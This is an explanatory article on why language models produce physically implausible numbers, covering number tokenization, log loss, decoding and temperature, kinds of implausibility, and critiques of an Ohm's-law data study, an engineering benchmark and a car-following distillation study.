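# Physically implausible numbers in language model predictions

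## How a language model writes a number and how a regression model computes one

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Text can contain numbers, so people also use these models to estimate physical quantities, such as how hard a car should brake. Sometimes the estimate is physically implausible, meaning that it breaks a physical law or limit or does not fit the situation in the question. Engineers have long had another way to estimate such quantities, the regression model, which computes a value from measurements. One explanation for the implausible estimates starts from the differences between the two kinds of model.

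The example throughout is car following, the task of choosing a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. A negative acceleration means braking. At −5.0 m/s², a car slows by 18 km/h every second. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model gave this value when the situation called for gentle acceleration.

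### Numbers as tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the process. Software called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its index in the list. A neural network takes the sequence and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, until the model produces a special token that ends the response. The index only marks a token's place in the list, whether the token is the digit 5 or the word "brake".

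The number −5.0 is normally split into four tokens, "−", "5", "." and "0". How a longer number is split depends on the tokenizer. The tokenizer in GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, 1,110 in all, according to *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). With these and a few signs such as the minus, the model can write any number. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports the same scheme in newer versions of Meta's Llama and in OpenAI's open models, while Google's PaLM, early Llama and Alibaba's Qwen give each digit its own token. Some models from the Chinese company DeepSeek also split numbers into single digits, according to *TokDrift* (2025).

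The number of tokens needed to write the same number can vary widely between tokenizers. *Benford's Curse* (2025) shows that a three-digit tokenizer splits 2718281.828459045 into seven tokens (271, 828, 1, the point, 828, 459, 045), while a single-digit tokenizer needs seventeen. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists 100 as one token in Llama-3, three in Gemma and Qwen, and four in Mistral and Phi, which add a token for a leading space. Older tokenizers were less regular. *Tokenization counts* (2024) describes how GPT-3 split different four-digit numbers in different places, while its successors split numbers into three-digit chunks from the left.

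How a tokenizer splits a number determines how much of it the model must predict in one step. To answer 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens must produce 578 all at once. A model with single-digit tokens produces the 5 first and the 7 and 8 in later steps, as *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains. Similarly, if such a model is predicting an acceleration and has written "−1", the final value could still be −1, −1.5 or −12.5.

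### The probability of a number, and log loss

Each token's probability depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole number is a product. With *x* standing for the prompt and any text the model has already written:

p(−5.0 | x) = p("−" | x) × p("5" | x, "−") × p("." | x, "−5") × p("0" | x, "−5.")

Suppose the four factors are 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. Their product, 0.216, is the probability the model gives the string "−5.0". The remaining 0.784 is spread over other strings, most of them numbers if the prompt asked for one. The model therefore has a probability distribution over every number it can write. *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) builds its analysis on this point.

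Training acts on these same probabilities. Developers feed the model a passage of text and, at each position, look up the probability it gave to the token that really comes next. The penalty is log loss, also called cross-entropy:

log loss = −log p(correct next token)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. For the invented −5.0, the four penalties are 0.51, 0.69, 0.11 and 0.22, which add up to 1.53, the same as −log 0.216. Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average penalty over all the tokens in a batch of text, with digits and commas counting equally.

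The penalty depends only on the probability the model gave the correct token. If the text has "5" and the model gave "5" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 whether the other 0.5 went to "4" or "9".

During training, the model always receives the true preceding tokens, even where its own prediction was wrong. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. When the model writes an answer, it instead continues from whatever it has written so far.

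### Decoding: from probabilities to one answer

The network supplies probabilities, and something still has to choose. Decoding is the procedure that turns the probabilities into one written answer.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same model always gives the same text for the same prompt. But the number it writes may not be the most probable one overall, because the most probable token at one step can begin a less probable number. According to Jurafsky and Martin, greedy decoding also makes general writing generic and repetitive, so most systems use sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that sampling picks one often enough to spoil the text. In a number, a wrong last decimal hardly matters, but a wrong leading digit or a missing minus sign greatly changes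 the answer.

Temperature adjusts how adventurous the draw is. The network first gives each token *i* a raw score *uᵢ*, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature, written τ, divides the scores before that conversion:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of τ = 1, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The most probable token rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At τ = 10, the four probabilities are nearly equal, between 0.23 and 0.27. Many systems also sample only from a short list of the most probable tokens. A user who samples several answers to one question can also report their mean, median or mode instead of a single answer.

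### What each stage of training rewards

Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages in training a modern language model. The first, pretraining, uses log loss on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and so rewards the model for giving high probability to the next token. Instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), keeps the same loss but applies it only to the response in pairs of instructions and responses. Both stages follow what can be called the generative objective, which is to give high probability to the text shown, one token at a time. Preference alignment uses reinforcement learning or related methods, which strengthen behaviour that earns a reward. The reward goes to whichever of two responses a person or another model preferred. The preferred response need not be true. In an example that the textbook reproduces from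 a public dataset, it tells the user that Americans call all bottled processed foods "smoothies". In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model earns a reward for an answer that passes a program's check, such as the correct result of a mathematics problem, or for meeting a formal requirement such as a set output format.

This last stage is especially useful for training models to write reasoning text, the steps that come before an answer (also called chain of thought). Users first obtained such steps by putting worked examples in the prompt, and current models produce them by default. Mechanically, reasoning text is more tokens. Once written, it joins the context from which the model computes the probabilities of the answer. If *r* is the reasoning and *a* the number, then

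p(a, r | x) = p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

and a different *r*, drawn from the same prompt, can bring a different distribution over *a*.

### The direct predictor

A regression model of the kind that matters here is a direct predictor: it takes measured inputs and returns a number, and its training makes the error in that number small. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, a car-following model is a function

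a = f(S; λ)

where *a* is the acceleration of the following car and λ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The state *S* holds three measurements: the car's speed *v*, the gap *s* to the car ahead, and the closing speed Δv, which is positive when the follower is the faster of the two. When the team generated driving situations to query, they let speed run from 0 to 40 m/s, the gap from 0.1 to 100 m and the closing speed from −5 to 5 m/s.

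The function *f* can take several forms. One is the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula in traffic research with a handful of physically meaningful parameters, such as the driver's desired speed. Another is a neural network, which has many more parameters, but they have no such physical meaning. In either case, researchers fit the parameters to data. HighD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, captures traffic every 0.04 seconds, and each moment when one vehicle follows another provides a state and the corresponding acceleration.

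Fitting means choosing λ so that the function's outputs lie close to the recorded values. The usual measure is the mean squared error over *N* examples, with *âᵢ* the target value for example *i*:

(1/N) × Σᵢ (âᵢ − f(Sᵢ; λ))²

If the target is −1 m/s², a prediction of −2 has a squared error of 1 and a prediction of −5 has a squared error of 16. Squared error is a predictive objective, meaning that the loss is lower when a numerical output is closer to the true value. Wang and colleagues fit a small neural network with this loss, although a language model had supplied their target accelerations. The formula is the same regardless of where the targets come from, so the network can only be as accurate as its targets.

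An acceleration matters for what it does to the car. Two update equations carry the car forward by a short interval Δt, with *x* now standing for its position along the road:

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜ Δt

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ Δt + ½ aₜ Δt²

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m behind another that holds a steady 13 m/s. If the model returns −1 m/s² and Δt = 0.1 s, the car slows to 14.9 m/s and advances 1.495 m. The car ahead advances 1.3 m, so the gap shrinks to about 19.8 m and the closing speed falls to 1.9 m/s. These values form the next state, from which the model returns a new acceleration, so an error in one acceleration carries into every later state. After a full second at −1 m/s², the car would be travelling at 14 m/s. After a full second at −5 m/s², it would be travelling at 10 m/s, which is 3 m/s slower than the car in front.

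### The two routes side by side

A language model can make the same prediction. Wang and colleagues write the three measurements into a prompt, ask for step-by-step reasoning and take the acceleration from the end of the response. They describe the result as the pair of reasoning and acceleration with the highest joint probability, and say they use greedy decoding to find it. Greedy decoding only approximates that pair, because it picks the most probable token at each step rather than the most probable response as a whole.

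A model can write numbers in tokens without being trained on general text. Song and Bahri attached different output heads to networks that read ordinary numerical features. One kind of head outputs a single value and is trained with squared error. Another writes the value as a series of tokens and is trained with log loss on the same measured data. The section below compares a general-purpose language model with a direct predictor, which is the more common case.

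| | Language model | Direct predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A prompt in words, with the speed, gap and closing speed written into it | The speed, gap and closing speed as numbers |
| Output | Reasoning text, then a number spelled in tokens | One number |
| What training rewards | High probability for the next token of the text shown; in later stages, preferred responses and answers that pass a check | A small squared error between the output and the target value |
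| How one answer is picked | Decoding: the most probable token, or a random draw, at each step | No choice to make: the function returns one value for each state |

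## What makes a predicted number physically implausible

Let *S* be the state described in the question and F(*S*) the set of values that physical law and the situation allow. A prediction *ŷ* is physically implausible when it lies outside F(*S*). If a model gives several numbers, the same test applies to their combination.

This definition does not include the true value, so a checker can reject some numbers without knowing the right answer, and a number can pass the test and still be wrong.

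### The kinds of implausible number

Some predicted numbers violate a fixed physical limit. A gas cannot have an absolute temperature below 0 K, and no engine can turn more than 100% of its heat into work. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of engineering problems whose grading instructions include an invented example in which a student subtracts 500 K from 300 K and reports a gas at −200 K. Other limits depend on values in the question. An engine that runs between a source at 500 K and surroundings at 300 K has a maximum (Carnot) efficiency of 1 − 300/500 = 0.4, so an answer of 0.55 is impossible even though it is below 1.

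Conservation laws constrain several numbers together. Suppose water flows steadily into a branching pipe at 2.0 kg/s, and a model gives 1.5 kg/s and 0.9 kg/s for the two outlets. Either figure could be right, but together they exceed the inflow by 0.4 kg/s. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, says that a weather forecast may similarly be precise about each region and still violate conservation laws overall.

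Numbers in one answer can also be inconsistent with each other. A model might predict that a car holds a steady 15 m/s and moves from the 100 m mark to the 130 m mark in one second. Those positions imply 30 m/s. Both speeds are ordinary for a car, and the answer alone does not show which number is wrong. (Recorded trajectories can contain similar mismatches, so real data do not always pass this test.)

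Some faults appear only when two predictions are compared. If the speeds of both cars are the same in two cases, a car-following model should not predict a lower acceleration for the larger gap. For the function *f* of the previous section, this means ∂f/∂s ≥ 0, where *s* is the gap. A model that predicts 0.3 m/s² for a gap of 20 m and −0.4 m/s² for a gap of 40 m violates this condition, although each value is a reasonable acceleration on its own.

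A number can also be physically possible in general but wrong for the conditions in the problem. Wasiq and colleagues report an example from a problem about the force needed to hold a plug in place at a pipe exit, where the fluid leaves as a jet. The model applied Bernoulli's equation, which relates pressure to speed in a flowing fluid, and calculated a pressure of about 364 kPa at the exit. Many pipes carry fluid at that pressure, but this jet leaves into open air, so its pressure at the exit is atmospheric, or zero on a gauge that measures pressure above atmospheric.

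### Errors of other kinds

Most wrong numbers are still physically plausible. They miss by a modest amount, as any estimate can. For example, in a problem about cooling an electronic chip, one of the models tested by Wasiq and colleagues used the properties of air at 25 °C instead of about 35 °C, which made its heat-transfer figure inaccurate.

A number can pass every physical check and still be far from the truth. In another problem from the benchmark, a model left out part of a satellite's rotation and underestimated its angular momentum by about 45%. A satellite could easily have the smaller value, so a filter for implausible numbers would miss the mistake, and someone would have to redo the calculation to find it.

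An unusual number may be correct. A driver who suddenly finds a stationary car ahead may brake at 8 m/s², which is rare in everyday traffic but right for the situation. A definition of implausibility based on probability would reject that value. Rathkopf discusses a probability-based definition of hallucination by Aithal and colleagues for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It counts an output *x* as a hallucination when the model's estimated probability density q(*x*) is no higher than a small threshold ε. Rathkopf objects that a filter built on this rule would remove genuine discoveries along with errors.

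A fabricated fact is a claim about something that does not exist. If a model invents a road test in which a car stopped from 100 km/h in 38 m, the distance may still be realistic. A model can also take every fact from the prompt correctly and still return an implausible number.

### Why "hallucination" is a poor fit

People usually call a language model's false statements hallucinations, a term that Rathkopf says commonly means outputs that are "incorrect yet superficially plausible". This describes the satellite's angular momentum well but not −200 K, because anyone who knows that the kelvin scale starts at zero can see that the number is wrong. Rathkopf makes a similar point about early image generators, which often drew hands with six fingers. Such errors are easy to spot when people know the subject well.

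An impossible number can still be "superficially" plausible. A temperature of −200 is normal in Celsius, and a reader who skims a long, fluent solution may not notice that the unit is kelvin. Whether an impossible number counts as a hallucination therefore depends partly on the reader, although its physical implausibility does not.

Rathkopf also defines a narrower class, the corrosive hallucination, as an error that changes the conclusions people draw, does not come from a deliberate simplification, and occurs where researchers have no known method for identifying when it is more or less likely. Rathkopf developed the idea for scientific models with complex outputs, such as protein structures, but it also helps classify single numbers. An impossible temperature could ruin a calculation, but one line of code can reject it. A number that is possible but does not fit the state it describes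 is closer to the corrosive class, because a checker has to understand the situation to reject it.

### Hard braking, and what the state allows

The acceleration of −5.0 m/s² that Wang and colleagues obtained from a language model is a useful test of the definition because a car can brake that hard on dry asphalt but not on ice. Tyre grip limits braking to roughly μ*g*, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and *g* is 9.8 m/s². On dry asphalt, μ is typically about 0.8, so the limit is close to 8 m/s². On ice, μ may be 0.1, which lowers the limit to about 1 m/s².

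On a dry road, everything depends on the traffic. If the car ahead holds a constant speed, the follower avoids hitting it by braking steadily at no less than

a = Δv² / (2s)

where Δv is again the closing speed. In the earlier example of a car at 15 m/s, 20 m behind another at 13 m/s, the necessary braking is 4/40 = 0.1 m/s². If the car ahead is stationary instead, the closing speed is 15 m/s and the necessary braking is 225/40, or about 5.6 m/s². Braking at 5 m/s² is fifty times what the follower needs in one case and too weak to prevent a crash in the other.

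Calling −5.0 implausible is open to objection even in the gentler case. No physical law forbids hard braking there, and the driver might have seen a child near the road, which the three measurements would not show. The judgement therefore assumes that the state contains everything relevant. It also needs a cutoff, because fit to a state is a matter of degree, unlike breaking a hard limit. A prediction of −0.5 m/s² seems reasonable in the gentler case and −5.0 does not, but there is no natural boundary between them, so anyone who reports a rate of unfit predictions has to state the cutoff they used.

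### Data that are too exact

Numbers can also be implausible because they agree too well. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, compared model-generated electrical data with measurements of a real short circuit. The measurements came from an earlier experiment by two of the three researchers. The circuit included diodes to limit the voltage and ran on a 2.5 V or 5 V supply. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote two Python programs that produced ten minutes of voltage, current, resistance and power values. The prompt for one program gave only the supply ratings and the basic equipment, while the prompt for the other described the full experimental procedure.

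The team then checked each dataset against Ohm's law by calculating a residual at every time step:

ε = R − V/I

Here *R* is the resistance in the data file, *V* the voltage and *I* the current. The typical residual (its root mean square) was 5.31 × 10⁻¹⁷ Ω in the generated data and 5.78 × 10⁻³ Ω in the measurements. The authors call the near-zero value a physical impossibility. They argue that real instruments add separate noise to voltage and current, so measured values never satisfy Ohm's law perfectly.

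The principle is sound. If resistance readings from a separate instrument all matched V/I to sixteen decimal places, nobody should believe them. But the same table would be unremarkable as the output of a simulation. Rathkopf makes a related point about a website of computer-generated cat pictures, which accurately show what cats look like but are false as portraits of particular cats. The state *S* in the definition therefore has to include what kind of data the numbers are supposed to be.

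But the experiment is a poor example of the principle. The prompt asked for a "computed" resistance, and according to the paper's appendix, the generated program typically added independent noise to voltage and current, then divided voltage by current. In that case R − V/I is zero by definition, and 10⁻¹⁷ Ω is the computer's rounding error. The main text contradicts the appendix by citing the tiny residual as proof that the model did not generate voltage and current independently.

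Recorded power in the measured data is equally exact, matching voltage times current to within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ W, and in this case Kimuya and colleagues treat the exactness as a sign of consistency. If the measured resistance had also been calculated by dividing the recorded voltage by the recorded current, its residual would vanish too. The residual's scatter of 5.78 × 10⁻³ Ω may come from averaging or rounding before the values were saved.

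Other features of the generated data are better evidence of a fault. At 2.5 V, the program written without the procedure gave an average current of 50 A, although the prompt specified a sensor with a 20 A range. The real circuit averaged 8.5 A. According to the paper, the program limited the current to the supply voltage divided by an internal resistance of 5% of the normal load. The normal load is 2.5 V / 0.25 A = 10 Ω, so the limit should have been 2.5 V / 0.5 Ω = 5 A. Either the program did not apply this limit or the paper describes it incorrectly. The noise was also unrealistic. Successive voltage measurements from the real circuit had a correlation of 0.47, because real sensors and supplies drift, while successive generated values had a correlation of only 0.05.

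The program based on the full procedure produced voltages that fell as the current rose, with correlations of −0.77 and −0.71. The authors call this nonsensical for a resistor, which is true if the resistance is constant. But they also say that the program used a short-circuit resistance anywhere between 0.001 and 0.02 Ω. If that resistance varied during the run, a higher value would have raised the voltage across the short and lowered the current, producing a negative correlation. Checking whether one quantity rises or falls with another is therefore a valid test of plausibility only when everything else stays fixed.

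### Whether the Novelty Horizon follows

Kimuya and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion. They define a "Novelty Horizon" beyond which a language model cannot reliably perform a task. A task lies beyond it if it requires any of the following:

- an output outside the range spanned by the training data
- causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not contain
- information from after the training data ends

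They argue that their circuit meets all three conditions, and that larger models, more data or better prompts cannot overcome the limit.

The experiment cannot support this. It covered only one model and one circuit, so it provides no evidence about the effect of scale. It also included no check of the training data, so the claim that the circuit lies outside that data is an assumption. The generated values came from a program's random-number generator, not directly from the model's token probabilities. Fresh noise at every time step was a poor modelling choice, but a programmer can add drift with a few lines of code.

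A second set of runs is more relevant here, because the model supplied the numbers without the researchers running a script. The paper reports current swings above 100 A in one of these datasets, extreme outliers in another, and Ohm's-law residuals of about 10⁻¹⁵ Ω. To get residuals that small by writing out digits, a model would have to give each resistance to about fifteen decimal places, unless the values happened to divide evenly. A program may therefore have done the arithmetic in these runs too.

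The standard of comparison, a "Modified Ohm's Law" that adds a diode term to the usual equation, also has a problem. Fitted to the real measurements, it gave R² values of −0.063 and −0.027, and a negative R² means that the equation predicts the data worse than their average does. The fitted resistance of 0.001 Ω was also the lowest value that the fitting procedure allowed, although the paper treats hitting the same bound as a sign of failure in the generated data.

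The experiment does support a narrower finding, that one model's programs gave currents and noise unlike those of this circuit.

### How often models fail a physical sanity check

EngVQA, an engineering benchmark by Wasiq and colleagues, is a more natural place to look for a failure rate. It contains 696 university-level problems with diagrams: 236 in thermodynamics, 171 in dynamics, 100 in mechanics of materials, 96 in heat and mass transfer and 93 in fluid mechanics. The team tested two models that accept images and text, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Both date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the stronger models of late 2026.

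Each model wrote its solution in eight labelled stages, from describing the problem to stating the final answer. Another model, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, graded each stage out of 10 with access to the reference solution. It then checked the whole solution for missing parts, wordiness and physical sanity. The sanity check is pass or fail, and a solution fails if it contains, for example, a negative absolute temperature, an efficiency above the Carnot limit or more fluid leaving a steady system than entering it. Failing reduces the final score by 10%. Separately, the final-answer stage can earn at most 2 out of 10 if the answer is physically impossible.

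The grading instructions mix several kinds of implausibility. They list mass that is not conserved and energy created from nothing, but also a temperature slightly below 0 °C where the problem implies something hot. That temperature breaks no physical law but doesn't fit the conditions in the problem.

Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 2.87 out of 10 overall and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.67. These scores grade whole solutions. The paper does not report how many solutions failed the sanity check, and the rate can't be calculated from its other results. Without the three whole-solution checks, the scores would be 4.75 and 2.35, so the checks lowered them by about 40% and 29%. The sanity check can lower a score by at most 10%, so missing parts and wordiness account for most of the loss.

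The final-answer grades give a rough upper bound on the share of impossible answers. They averaged 5.74 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 3.41 for Qwen3-VL-8B. If a share *p* of answers was impossible and earned at most 2, and the rest earned at most 10, the average could be no higher than 10 − 8p. That puts *p* at no more than 53% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 82% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Many physically possible answers also lost marks for inaccuracy, so the true shares could be far lower, even close to zero.

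The reliability of the sanity check is uncertain too. Nine students reviewed it on four problems each, and the correlation between their scores and the automatic ones was 0.974. But the students saw the automatic scores and said whether each was too high or too low. The researchers then adjusted each score by at most two points, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

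## The car-following case and the argument drawn from it

The acceleration of −5.0 m/s² comes from a project mainly about traffic, which Wang and colleagues published in *Communications in Transportation Research* in December 2025. They wanted a car-following model that works on unfamiliar roads. A model fitted to one road often does badly on another because every dataset covers only some of the situations drivers meet. Language models train on traffic regulations, driving manuals and much else, so the team used one as a source of general knowledge about driving. They call the method Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning (KIDL).

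The team chose DeepSeek V2.5, a 2024 language model, for its benchmark results and low price. It supplied accelerations for thousands of artificial driving situations, and a small neural network then learned to reproduce them. In this method, known as knowledge distillation, the large model is called the teacher and the small one the student.

One reason for using a student is speed. In an automotive test described in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Google's newer Gemini 3 Flash took 17.5 seconds on average to respond and 103 seconds at worst. A car at 15 m/s travels more than 260 m in 17.5 seconds. Two further reasons, given by Wang and colleagues, are that language models sometimes produce wrong answers and that a model that takes in and returns text is hard to analyse mathematically.

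### The prompt and the formula

Each query had two parts. The first was a fixed system message that set out the background, the objective, some guidelines, the reasoning steps and the output format. Its only two rules about driving were to stay safe and to keep the acceleration within plausible physical limits. The team left out further guidance to avoid biasing the answers. The second part gave the three measurements and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

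The model therefore had an instruction about physical limits when it answered −5.0, and on a dry road that answer obeys it.

Wang and colleagues write the model's choice, the most probable pair of reasoning and acceleration, as a formula:

(a\*, r\*) = arg max P(a, r | g(S); λ)

Here *g*(*S*) is the prompt with the state *S* written into it, and λ stands for the language model's weights. The acceleration *a* comes from a fixed set of possible values, and *r* is any reasoning text that could lead to it. "Arg max" selects the pair of *r* and *a* with the highest probability. The formula doesn't include the true acceleration, so the selected value can be far from it.

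### The miscalculated time to collision

Time to collision is the time until the following car would hit the one ahead if both kept their present speeds:

TTC = s / Δv

As before, *s* is the gap and Δv the closing speed. The formula applies only when the follower is faster. In an invented example, a 20 m gap that closes at 2 m/s gives a time to collision of 10 s, which leaves plenty of time for gentle braking. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) tested language models as driving agents and told them to treat any time to collision below 2 s as dangerous.

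In Wang and colleagues' example, they queried DeepSeek V2.5 five times about the same situation. Four responses gave +1 m/s². In the other, the model miscalculated the time to collision in its reasoning text and then answered −5 m/s². They consider +1 appropriate and call −5 a hallucination, meaning a prediction that departs from plausible driving behaviour or physical dynamics.

A simple error can make a safe situation look urgent. In the invented example, if the follower were travelling at 15 m/s and the model divided the gap by that speed instead of the closing speed, it would get a time to collision of 1.3 s instead of 10 s.

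But a short time to collision does not by itself make braking at 5 m/s² necessary. Behind a car at constant speed, the necessary braking is Δv²/(2*s*), which equals Δv/(2 × TTC). With a closing speed of 2 m/s and the mistaken 1.3 s, this is about 0.75 m/s². At that closing speed, 5 m/s² is necessary only once the time to collision falls to 0.2 s. Closing speeds in the study's artificial situations went no higher than 5 m/s, and even at 5 m/s, braking this hard is necessary only if the gap is 2.5 m or less. Either the miscalculation was extreme, or the model also predicted harder braking than its calculated time to collision required, which would be a separate error in the step from the time to collision to the acceleration.

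### The remedy: a vote, then a small network

Wang and colleagues' first change was to the formula. Instead of looking for the most probable pair, they add up the probability of each acceleration over all the reasoning that could lead to it:

a\* = arg max Σᵣ P(a, r | g(S); λ)

The two formulas can pick different numbers. Suppose one line of reasoning leads to −5 and has a probability of 0.12, while six different lines lead to +1 and have a probability of 0.10 each. The most probable pair contains −5. After adding up, +1 has a total of 0.60 and wins easily. (These figures are invented too.)

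Nobody can list every possible reasoning text, so the team approximated the sum by sampling five responses and taking a majority vote. In the example above, the vote returned +1.

The team repeated this for 10,000 artificial situations and collected 50,000 responses. They drew speeds, gaps and relative speeds from bell-shaped distributions with cut-offs, based on the general pattern of three sets of traffic recordings: HighD from Germany, and two from the NGSIM project, which filmed the I-80 and US-101 freeways in California. The student network never trained on the recordings themselves, but its training situations resembled the traffic on which the team later tested it.

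The student learned the voted accelerations with squared error, and the team added two kinds of constraint. The first, monotonicity, combines the condition that a larger gap should never lower the acceleration with a similar one, that a higher closing speed should never raise it. During training, the network paid a penalty for every breach:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ [ max(0, −∂âᵢ/∂sᵢ) + max(0, ∂âᵢ/∂Δvᵢ) ]

In this formula, *âᵢ* is the network's own prediction. Each term is zero when the response has the right direction and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. The general version also penalises a network that accelerates more at higher speeds, but the team's search for the best settings gave that term a weight of zero.

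The second constraint concerns string stability, the property that a small disturbance fades as it passes back through a line of cars. The condition, for traffic in which speeds and gaps are steady, is

f_v² − 2f_s + 2f_v f_Δv > 0

where f_v, f_s and f_Δv are the rates at which the acceleration changes with speed, gap and closing speed. With monotonicity alone, the network failed this condition at every steady state. The team also simulated 100 cars in a line, with the leader slowing at 0.5 m/s² for three seconds and then speeding up again. The disturbance grew along the line under the network with monotonicity alone and shrank once the team had added the second constraint.

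### Errors and collisions

Wang and colleagues tested the networks by using them to control a simulated car behind each recorded lead car, then comparing the resulting gaps with the real ones. The error is the root mean square difference in metres, given as a weighted average over the three datasets. For comparison, they fitted three traditional kinds of model to each dataset: the Intelligent Driver Model, a plain neural network, and a "physics-informed" network that combines the two.

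| Model | Source of its accelerations | Error (m) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student network | All 50,000 responses | 6.366 | 0 |
| Student network | One random response per situation | 6.325 | 0 |
| Student network | Majority vote | 6.285 | 0 |
| Student network | Majority vote, with monotonicity | 5.832 | 0 |
| Student network | Majority vote, with monotonicity and string stability | 5.585 | 0 |
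| Intelligent Driver Model | Traffic recordings | 6.218 to 13.600 | 0 |
| Physics-informed network | Traffic recordings | 7.371 to 9.294 | 76 to 162 |
| Plain neural network | Traffic recordings | 7.709 to 11.377 | 127 to 249 |

The majority vote reduced the error by about 1.3% compared with training on all the responses. Adding the monotonicity constraint then reduced it by 7.2%, and adding string stability reduced it by a further 4.2%. Without the two constraints, the student was slightly less accurate than the best version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000, but with both it was about 10% more accurate.

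Even the 1.3% may overstate the value of voting, because a network trained on one random response per situation got about half of that improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that the random choice filtered out outliers, but on average a random choice keeps outliers in the same proportion. The change from 6.366 to 6.325 may just be normal variation between training runs, and so may the further change to 6.285, which is no larger.

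There is also reason to expect a small effect here, because a network trained with squared error on five different accelerations for the same state learns to predict something close to their mean. If four answers are +1 and one is −5, the mean is −0.2, so averaging has already removed most of the hard braking. The experiment therefore compares averaging with voting, and does not show what would happen if a car acted on one raw response at a time.

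More surprisingly, every network that learned from the language model avoided collisions, including the one trained on all 50,000 responses, mistakes included. Networks trained directly on recorded traffic had between 76 and 249 collisions. Recorded drivers rarely come close to crashing, so a network trained only on their behaviour has few examples of how to avoid a crash. The artificial situations included gaps as small as 0.1 m, and the language model's prompt included an instruction to drive safely. The Intelligent Driver Model also had no collisions, since its formula increases braking as the gap closes.

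*GenFollower* (2024) had earlier reached a similar result with a language model that predicted accelerations itself. Without any training for the task, the model had no collisions on driving data from Waymo, while a neural network crashed in 30% of simulated cases. However, this kind of collision count would not detect needless braking like the −5 case, because such braking would endanger the car behind and does not make a car hit the one ahead.

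Because of the cost, Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V2.5 itself on only 25 trajectories of 15 seconds each from the I-80 recordings. Its error was 4.060 m, compared with 4.161 m for the student trained on majority votes and 3.761 m for the student with monotonicity. The sample is too small to rank the three with confidence, and these errors can't be compared with those in the table, which come from all three datasets.

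The constrained networks matched the language model's voted accelerations less closely but simulated real driving better, which suggests that some of those accelerations were wrong. The student trained on votes differed from the voted accelerations by 20.6% of their average size. The difference rose to 29.7% with the monotonicity constraint and to 33.7% with both constraints.

Four other teachers gave broadly similar results. A student of OpenAI's GPT-4o had the lowest error, slightly below that of DeepSeek V2.5's student, and a student of the smaller GPT-4o-mini had the highest. Alibaba's Qwen-Max also produced a student with lower error than the smaller Qwen-Plus did. Better language models seem to make better teachers, although all five had the same kind of training objective.

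### The explanation in four premises

Wang and colleagues attribute errors like the −5 case to a mismatch between the "generative objective" of a language model and the "predictive objective" of a car-following model. A traditional model maps the state directly to an acceleration, while a language model produces a coherent response that contains both reasoning and a number. A review from the same year, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), similarly warns that models which optimise for likelihood are not guaranteed to be correct, and lists "physically impossible traffic dynamics" as a possible result.

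Set out in full, the explanation needs four premises:

1. Next-token training does not reward a number for being close to the true value.
2. Decoding returns the most likely text, which need not contain the best estimate.
3. The final number inherits any error in the reasoning text before it.
4. A direct predictor avoids these problems, because its training rewards closeness and it computes the number straight from the state.

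Premise 1 describes log loss correctly, since the penalty depends only on the probability of the correct token. But a model trained with a loss that ignores distance can still produce accurate numbers if it learns the right probabilities. Training experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

The KIDL study cannot settle that question, because its models differ in too many ways. DeepSeek V2.5 was trained on general text without the traffic recordings, while the plain neural networks were trained almost entirely on those recordings. If one model does better, the cause could be the data, the form of the input or the training objective. A fair test would train similar networks on the same data and change only the objective.

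The student networks come somewhat closer to such a test, and their results do not support the explanation. The students were trained with squared error, a predictive objective, but the one trained on majority votes did no better than the language model on the 25 trajectories. Squared error brought that student close to its targets, which came from the language model. The clear improvement on the larger test came from the constraints, which contained knowledge about driving that the team supplied.

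Premise 2 fits the formula for the most probable pair of reasoning and acceleration, but it fits the example less well. Wang and colleagues say their model uses greedy decoding, which should give the same response every time. Five queries gave two different answers, so the responses almost certainly came from random sampling. The most frequent answer was +1, which was also the appropriate one, so the −5 looks more like an unlucky draw than the model's most likely answer. This is still a failure of decoding, but of a different kind, which a majority vote can correct. A vote is less likely to work when most of the samples are wrong.

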